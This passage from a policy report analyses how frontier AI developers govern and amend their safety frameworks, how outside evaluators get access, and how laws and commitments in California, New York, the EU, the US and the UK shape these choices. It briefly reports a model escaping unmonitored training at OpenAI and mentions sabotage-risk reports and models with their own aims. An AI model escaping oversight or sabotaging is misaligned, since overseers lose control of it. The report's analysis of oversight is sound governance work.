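Reviewers who learn how a model works, or where its security is weak, become targets for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

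Companies can reduce the danger of leaks by having reviewers work on site, using company computers, and by logging every file they open. Deciding what reviewers can publish is harder, because a detail that a company considers a trade secret can also show that a model is dangerous. Some contracts give the company final approval. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June. Anthropic's October agreement is better because readers can learn that METR objects to a redaction without learning the secret.

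#### No agreed standard exists

Unlike a financial auditor, who compares accounts with established accounting rules, an AI evaluator often has to decide what to measure, how hard to try and what counts as a pass. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. These problems mainly make it harder to check whether the company judged the risk correctly. Checking whether a required test took place or whether a risk officer received the result does not require better evaluation science.

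Reviewers could also agree on how to report their findings before they agree on how to test. In October METR proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. These conditions would show readers how much the reviewer had been able to examine, though they wouldn't make a weak test stronger.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found that none included a promise not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings. Anthropic has since accepted limits on interference in its agreement with METR. A promise in the framework would also cover later reviewers, including those who are less well known than METR and have less bargaining power.

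## Who may change a framework, and on what terms?

A developer can usually rewrite its own safety framework without approval from anyone outside the company. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, several executives and the Safety Advisory Group may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal team runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the committee can reject them.

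The easier a framework is to change, the less it constrains the developer. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test, and a new model scores 61% a week before launch. If the chief executive can raise the threshold to 65% that afternoon, the company can launch on time without those safeguards and truthfully report that it followed its framework, and a compliance review would find no violation.

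### Three ways to loosen a rule

- A formal revision replaces the text. Outsiders can compare the old and new versions, so this is the easiest change to notice.
- Reinterpretation leaves the text alone and changes what the company takes it to mean. Staff might decide that 61% doesn't count because some of the tasks were unrepresentative. Outsiders learn about this only if someone tells them.
- A competitor clause allows a company to lower its safeguards when its rivals lack them. Using the clause requires no amendment, because the permission was in the text all along.

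Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and for approving relevant development and deployment decisions. Somebody has to interpret ambiguous rules, and the officer probably knows them best. But an officer under pressure to approve a launch could read a rule narrowly without the board approval needed to change its text.

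A developer can reinterpret its framework in good faith without outsiders noticing. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. It had not formally updated the policy, which was ambiguous about whether the change required an update. Anthropic believed the new tests were stronger, and they may have been, but the public learned of the change only because the company reviewed its own compliance and published the result.

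### What developers have changed

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Version 3.0, from September 2025, removed the names of the three internal councils and made updates to safety cases discretionary. The second change weakens the framework, because a safety case that was sound at release can fail a few months later, when attackers have found new ways around the safeguards.

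Stelling and colleagues found that revisions had weakened some developers' commitments without clear justification. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on past updates and changes, but including such a section doesn't guarantee that a developer will explain its changes clearly.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework strengthened the technical rules but left the company's governance as vague as before. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack post, the company added "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches the main thresholds. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside governments.

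#### xAI

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 covered only future models "not currently in development", and the company promised an update within three months. The finished version took six, and xAI had changed "would" to "may". xAI's August 2025 framework describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". In xAI's defence, it had clearly labelled the earlier text a draft, so it was revising a proposal more than breaking a settled promise. Readers who judged the company by the draft still ended up with less than they had expected.

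xAI then published two more versions of its framework. The December 2025 version appeared days before California's SB 53 took effect and includes a statement that it complies with the law. The June 2026 version also borrows terms from the EU's Code of Practice.

#### Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. Its published reasons included ambiguous test results, slow government action and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved its more ambitious standards into recommendations for the whole industry. It will follow these recommendations unconditionally only where they match its own plans.

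Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case had to explain how Anthropic had brought the risk from a model with its own aims down to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement to write the case, leaving only a much higher threshold for automated research.

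The revision looks a lot like rewriting a rule just before it applies, though Anthropic openly described it as restructuring the policy before models reached the higher levels. Anthropic had also begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and version 3.0 requires a broader risk report every three to six months. So Anthropic gave up a duty that would have applied only above a threshold and accepted a similar one that applies regularly. The new duty is easier to meet, because the company can go ahead even if it reports that the risk is high.

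Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some changes strengthened oversight. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the minimum audience for unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees, though the others still receive a lightly redacted copy.

The company also redefined the remaining research threshold twice. Since July, Anthropic has not counted it as crossed if overall AI progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools have made progress much faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress would have halved without AI tools and the tools double it again, the overall pace is unchanged and the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which is sensible. But Anthropic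 itself would face the consequences of crossing the threshold it keeps redefining.

#### OpenAI

Developers need to be able to amend their frameworks to close gaps like the one that led OpenAI to revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped. The revision, announced in August 2026, is meant to bring together safeguards for training and deployment.

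OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by November 18, when it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In the meantime, some of its most important new rules, such as the 30-minute limit for resolving serious alerts, come from a blog post. OpenAI didn't say in that post who may change them, so an executive might be able to relax them without amending anything.

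### When a rival's safeguards set the standard

Competitor clauses have grown broader over time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic's 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

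OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's condition was that overall risk must not rise, according to The Decoder.

The argument for these clauses is strongest when the risk is misuse. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, criminals will use that one. A company that holds back its own model then loses customers and influence without preventing many attacks.

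But the clauses can lower standards even if every company follows its own rules. Imagine two companies, North and South, whose filters let through 1% of dangerous requests. Each company's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards to match a rival's. South rushes out a model with a filter that lets through 3%, intending to fix it later. North then invokes its clause and moves to 3%. South now has no reason to fix its filter, because its own clause allows it to match North. Both companies stay at 3%, although neither ever decided that this rate was acceptable.

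The decline can continue if "equivalent" is defined loosely. If each company may be up to a fifth worse than the other, four more revisions, two by each company, would raise the figure from 3% to about 6.2% (3 × 1.2⁴), though each step would look minor. OpenAI's condition would prevent this if the company measured overall risk against a fixed baseline, but not if it measured against the latest state of the market.

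A rival's carelessness is a much weaker reason to relax safeguards against accidents than safeguards against misuse. Suppose two developers, North and South, each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model. If both let that chance rise to 3%, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year rises from about 2% to about 6%, assuming the failures are independent. North's accident risk adds to South's, whereas a criminal who already has South's model may gain little from North's.

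Anthropic's current clauses about competitors mostly call for more caution rather than less. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument that those models are safe, it promises to match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying its own models if necessary. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make such an argument for its own models or no longer believes the lead is significant. If a competitor develops a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a launch.

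Williams and Freund welcome the last promise because it could start a race to the top. They also point out that the old policy began with strict safeguards and allowed exceptions, while the new one begins with weaker promises and adds stricter ones under certain conditions. This matters when evidence about rivals is missing, which Anthropic expects to happen often. In those cases the weaker promises now stay in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the strict safeguards.

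### How easy should it be to change the rules?

Early thresholds and procedures are partly guesses, and some will be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required thorough testing every three months, and the company once finished three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well. That explanation could be an excuse for missing a deadline, but a company should also change a rule that makes its tests worse. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) states that the company expects to revise it "significantly over time".

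A rigid promise can also bias the risk assessment it depends on. If crossing a threshold means a pause that costs billions, everyone assessing the model has a reason to conclude that it falls just below the threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as one reason for its rewrite. A company may find it easier to be honest about the risk if it can adjust what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

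Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under its old policy anyway. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the competitor clause to escape it, but that would have encouraged the company to argue that the extra risk from its models was small even when it wasn't. They thought it was better to drop the pledge openly.

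The opposing argument is that a written commitment is useful only when keeping it becomes burdensome, which is also when a company will find the best reasons to change it. If the company then changes it, the framework has not helped the outsiders who relied on it to predict the company's behaviour. Softening a rule in several small steps has the same effect, and each step attracts less attention.

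Another remedy for distorted measurements is to let someone independent decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Weakening the consequence of crossing it removes the temptation to cheat, but also much of the protection. Although Anthropic's pledge was always conditional, Williams and Freund note that many people took it as binding and that the company didn't correct them. They worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding comparable transparency.

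Both sides have a point, and the disagreement is partly about timing. A company has little to gain from cheating when it corrects a threshold that its models are far below, but the same correction is suspicious when a model is about to cross it. In May 2025, for instance, the month it first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop. Its explanation was reasonable, since few employees could steal a model and the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if its security had already met the original standard.

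### Controls on amendment

| Control | What it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | A change by management alone | Directors hear mostly management's reasons |
| Consulting an outside body | A change that no outsider has questioned | The company can ignore the advice |
| Public change log | A quiet deletion | Readers may learn of the change after it takes effect |
| Notice period | A change just before a launch | It can delay urgent improvements |
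| No changes during a release decision | A rule rewritten to fit one model | The company may be stuck with a bad rule |

Anthropic has the first three. Its change log for version 3.4 describes five changes and gives reasons for most of them. The log is less helpful for version 3.0, the biggest revision, whose entry is a short note and a link to a separate post. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but lists none for version 3.0, probably because almost everything changed.

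Neither Anthropic's procedure nor the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes a notice period or a bar on changes during a release decision. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A notice period and a bar would do the most to prevent last-minute changes, and developers could adopt both without giving up much flexibility.

The simplest way to govern changes is to treat tightening a rule differently from loosening it. A company could tighten a rule immediately but would have to announce a looser one, say, 60 days in advance. Any model already in testing would remain under the old rule. This would also work for a company that always has some model under review, because it could keep improving the framework for later models.

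Some changes tighten one rule and loosen another, as version 3.0 did. The company should treat such a change as a loosening unless the board committee decides otherwise. If the old rule turns out to be badly wrong, the committee could grant an exception for a particular model and publish its reasons before the launch. Granting an exception is more honest than amending the rule, because it leaves a record that the model did not meet the old rule.

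### California's rule on changes

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it revisits and updates the document, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The statute prohibits developers from materially weakening a framework without disclosing the change, which is a clear improvement on the revisions that Stelling and colleagues criticised. But developers may still weaken a framework without giving advance notice or getting outside approval. A developer could change a rule, launch a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

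The requirement in California's SB 53 to justify framework changes may also not cover the promises people care about most. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law and puts practices that go beyond legal requirements in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents. If regulators accept this division, either company could probably weaken its voluntary framework without having to justify the change under SB 53.

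The law's fines give developers a reason to keep the two separate. A company that risks a penalty for breaking its own framework will be tempted to put only promises it is confident it can keep in the legal document, or to write "may" where it would once have written "would". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as combining flexibility with independent accountability. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. If the state accepts very general documents, companies will have few specific commitments to weaken, so the duty to justify changes will rarely apply.

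## What governance do laws and public commitments require?

Most of the new laws require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide which roles and checks to include. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further and lists the roles. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House a similar set of checks, but the promise is not legally binding.

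Fines for breaking a framework give a company a reason to promise less. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the framework the company gets to write.

| Instrument | Scope | Governance it asks for | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, with enough resources and a healthy risk culture | European Commission, under the AI Act: 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
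| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year | A published framework that describes internal governance practices | State attorney general: $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Much the same as in California | State attorney general: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
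| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and an independent board committee | None | September 2026 |

### The EU Code names the roles

The Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chapter's eighth commitment is about governance. It divides responsibility for risk into four parts and describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be good enough:

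- Oversight of the whole risk process goes to a board committee or another independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, and they assign parts of it to managers below them.
- Support and monitoring go to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance, which means checking whether the risk process is adequate, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the overseeing body.

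These roles match those in the three lines model almost one to one. The commitment also calls for companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Its criteria for risk culture are leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions, and pay that doesn't reward excessive risk-taking.

A company that adopts the whole arrangement gets the benefit of the presumption, but it may propose a different arrangement instead. The arrangement includes internal and external auditors only "if available", so a company with no internal audit team hasn't clearly broken the commitment.

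Anthropic, for example, would not qualify for the presumption if it relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, for support and monitoring, because he is also its chief science officer. It could assign the role to someone else or argue that its own arrangement works just as well.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework is weak in a different way, because its general statement about allocating responsibilities closely follows the Code's wording. The company may have told the EU AI Office more, but it has not publicly explained how it meets the requirement.

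#### Signing and refusing

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that refuse to sign the EU's Code of Practice are still bound by the AI Act, and must find another way to show the Commission that they meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Signatories can use the Code to show this, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Fines are for breaching the Act rather than the Code, so a company without a risk officer isn't automatically breaking the law.

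The Code gives companies less room to minimize their commitments, because it sets the list of responsibilities and they can't shorten it. They still have an incentive to promise less in the parts they write themselves. Signatories set their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. This gives it a reason to choose criteria it can easily meet, although it has to justify them to the AI Office.

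### California enforces what companies write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. For the ninth, governance, the developer must describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The list does not mention a risk officer, internal auditor or board committee.

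Companies must describe their approach, which is a much weaker duty than having to adopt a particular check. The fifth subject, for example, is the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations, and a company could arguably comply by explaining that it seldom uses them. When it releases a model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but it may report that they were not involved at all.

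The fourth subject is more useful. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. So the law at least treats extensive internal use as a decision to be made, but it doesn't require the company to say who makes it.

#### How strong is the incentive to promise less?

Suppose a promise is worth *b* to a company, in trust from customers and regulators. Let *q* be the chance that the company will break it, *d* the chance that the attorney general finds out and wins the case, and *F* the cost to the company of losing. If the company considers only its own interest, it makes the promise when

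*b* > *q* × *d* × *F*.

With a 10% chance of a breach, a 20% chance of a successful case if a breach occurs, and the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $20,000. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A promise that the company values at less than $20,000 probably had little value to others.

The fine is only part of what a case could cost the company, however. A case would expose internal emails, and anyone suing over a later disaster could use the result. If losing cost the company $100 million in total, the expected cost of the same promise would be $2 million. The statute also doesn't specify how to count violations, so the fines themselves could become large if the attorney general counted each model or each day separately.

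A company can reduce the legal risk of breaking its published promises by keeping them more reliably, which is the law's purpose. It can also reduce that risk by replacing firm promises with wording such as "as appropriate", and the published framework will look about as complete as before.

#### What companies have done so far

The timing of the retreats by xAI and Anthropic doesn't fit the simple explanation that the fine caused them. xAI softened its draft a month before the governor signed SB 53, although the bill was already before the legislature. Anthropic dropped its pledge about eight weeks after the law took effect, but the pledge was in a policy that Anthropic treats as voluntary.

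OpenAI and Anthropic each have separate legal and voluntary documents, which suggests that the law gives companies with the strongest frameworks a reason to keep their best promises out of the legal document. Several developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the law also seems to have pushed the companies with the thinnest frameworks to write more.

A promise that a developer moves to a voluntary document is still partly subject to the law. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their management of catastrophic risk, including statements outside the legal framework. If OpenAI announced that it had followed its Preparedness Framework when it knew it hadn't, the attorney general could sue. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it wouldn't normally apply to a sincere promise that the company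 later broke.

The attorney general could also argue that the voluntary document counts as a legal one. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a court agreed, keeping the voluntary and legal documents separate would be much less useful, and lawyers would probably soften the voluntary ones.

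#### Who would notice a breach?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects that nobody systematically checks whether developers comply with SB 53. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, is more optimistic. It argues that policymakers know too little about AI to write detailed rules but should not wait until they know more. It says SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

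California law requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The law doesn't give the office the right to inspect a company or rerun a test. The office can compare successive summaries, which might reveal an inconsistency, but each summary is the company's own account.

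The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that state officials learn enough about serious incidents. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, such as which companies it covers, how officials sort incident reports by urgency and how detailed a framework must be.

The choice of how much detail to require has the most bearing on the incentive to promise less. If a framework has to name the person who approves a launch and the evidence that person sees, a company can't just write "as appropriate". But the statute doesn't explicitly allow any agency to reject a framework as too vague. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that a vague document doesn't "describe" the company's approach, and companies could reasonably reply that the legislature chose not to require more detail.

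The Carnegie report discloses that several people who worked on it have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices. One writer moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group moved to OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but sets higher fines for repeated violations and creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

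The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own framework said. The final law dropped this rule. The rule would have been hard to apply because there is no agreed standard for unreasonable risk, but a company couldn't have avoided it by promising less in its framework.

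*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws. The Illinois measure also requires annual independent audits from 2028. This addresses the main complaint about California's SB 53, because an auditor would examine a company's records every year even if no journalist or whistleblower had raised a suspicion.

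Audits could also give companies more reason to promise less. In the earlier example, with a total cost of $100 million, raising the chance of catching a breach from 20% to 80% would raise the expected cost of the promise from $2 million to $8 million. If auditors check only whether a company did what it wrote, the easiest way to pass is to write less. To prevent that, auditors would also have to assess whether the framework is adequate.

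A company that releases a major model every few months will have released several before the first Illinois audit begins.

### Rewarding companies that accept more checks

A law could instead reward companies for making demanding promises. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that opts in would have to show that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, it would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models.

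Ball prefers private bodies because he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Several bodies could try different standards and ways of checking, and the government could see which worked. He would also regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly. This suits risk governance well, since board committees and risk officers are part of the company.

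California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private organisations to certify developers, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would create a way for the public to report misconduct, but it wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor.

Offering legal protection as a reward gives companies a reason not to promise too little, because they would lose that protection. The scheme's weakness is that developers choose who certifies them, so a body that sets a demanding standard may lose clients to a more lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. Government oversight could prevent it if officials are willing to withdraw a lenient body's authorisation, but they would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was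 meant to spare them from acquiring.

The price is also real. A person harmed by someone's misuse of a certified model would find it harder to recover money from the developer, and fear of such lawsuits is itself a reason for developers to be careful. The exchange is worthwhile only if certification makes companies safer than the threat of being sued would have done. (Ball was the adviser on the Carnegie report who later joined OpenAI. When he wrote the proposal he was a fellow at Fathom, a group that supported SB 813.)

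### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
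2. An internal team determines whether these controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it has found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, monitoring and detection.
4. An independent board committee oversees the reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord covers checking better than SB 53 does. In the ratings by Stelling and colleagues, the median developer scored 10% or less on each of internal audit, external audit and board risk committees. The Accord covers decision-making much less thoroughly. It doesn't call for a risk owner or an executive risk officer, and it doesn't specify who may stop a launch.

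It also leaves the important details of the audit to the companies. They choose and pay the auditor, and the text sets no standard for the auditor's qualifications or independence. Nobody has to publish the results. The board committee must ensure that problems get fixed, but a company could fix them after launch.

#### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it creates no penalty and assigns no agency to supervise it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports an argument that it could still be enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that announces a safeguard and doesn't provide it might be liable for the false claim.

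An FTC deception case is most plausible when an investigator can check the promise, such as a commitment to have an independent board committee. Whether a company's internal controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, and Cato notes that the Accord doesn't say who would decide. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. For a first deceptive statement, it usually obtains an order, and it can seek fines if the company later breaks that order.

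Cato mostly likes the Accord but worries that it puts no limits on the government. A favourable audit might or might not protect a company from legal action, and officials could use other means, such as export controls, to punish a company they disliked. A new developer that never signed would have no duties, at least until courts came to treat the Accord as an industry standard.

The six companies accepted all four layers of the Accord in a single day, probably in part because they would face so little penalty for breaking their promise. If the FTC began to enforce it, they would have a reason to interpret each layer narrowly, and other companies would have a reason not to sign.

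#### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the clearest steps, signing agreements with outside evaluators in October and November. But both had promised to do so in September, before the Accord existed, and both already had board safety committees.

On November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Accord doesn't call for delays. So there is some evidence that signatories are acting cautiously, but almost none that the Accord is the reason.

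### Could Congress override the states?

The Accord's text suggests that lawmakers might eventually turn its steps into law. Congress has so far argued mostly about pre-emption, or overriding state laws with a federal one.

A June draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposes preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter opposing a three-year freeze, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use it in court to strike down state measures (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, objected at a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

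In July Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws described above. The word "new" would invite lawsuits. Illinois could argue that it adopted its audit requirement before the bill passed, and a developer could reply that the requirement is new because the first audit isn't due until 2028.

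After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan changed direction. Her November 19 outline would make the federal law a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. As of December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

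A federal minimum that states can exceed is better for risk governance than a freeze on state laws, because states can add a requirement when an incident reveals a gap. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, objects that differing state rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. His objection is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker for these laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. A harder problem is deciding which law is "more protective". If a state required faster incident reports while federal law required better audits, a court would have to choose between them.

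The Trump administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

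The group is right in its main point that a president can't repeal a state law by order, but pressure can work before a bill becomes law. Fiefia's own bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

### The British proposal: a regulator that can stop a launch

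None of the American measures gives officials a general power to stop a dangerous launch. A UK House of Commons committee proposed such a power in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the evidence and the recommendations.

Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. The committee found that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and that developers can't reliably recall some models once copies have spread. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns.

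The committee wants a new law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, with powers to:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit a release;
- suspend a service when nobody can adequately control its risks.

Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limit ministers set. This in effect applies the three lines principle to government, because separate bodies would study the risk, set the limit and enforce it. A significant change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment.

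If a regulator set the limit instead of each company's own framework, companies would lose most of their incentive to promise less. They would instead have a reason to present their models as safely below the official limit, so the regulator's power to demand independent verification matters as much as its power to stop a release. The regulator would also need to be willing to use these powers, and an official would find it as hard as a chief executive does to block a popular product because of an ambiguous biology test.

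The powers would also have geographical limits. A British regulator could suspend a service for British customers, but most frontier training takes place in the United States. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* similarly argues that an emergency "kill switch", which the UK government had rejected, would work only with international agreement.

The government has since moved closer to the committee's position on verification. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage their risks, and that developers should report incidents. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that he hopes to secure an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent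 and offered them the AI Security Institute's help, which they can decline.

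## Has this kind of governance reduced risk in other industries?

The record is mixed. In the 2007–2008 financial crisis, US banks with powerful risk officers and active risk committees did somewhat better than other banks. But when a later law forced more banks to create these roles, researchers found no evidence that the roles had reduced risk. Investigators of the HBOS collapse, the Columbia accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes all found people whose job was to spot danger but who couldn't act on it. The best example of effective checks is American nuclear power, where operators had reasons to accept them that AI developers mostly lack.

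### Banks with powerful risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index from six facts about each company. Four were about the chief risk officer (banks' name for an executive risk officer): whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive and was among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average.

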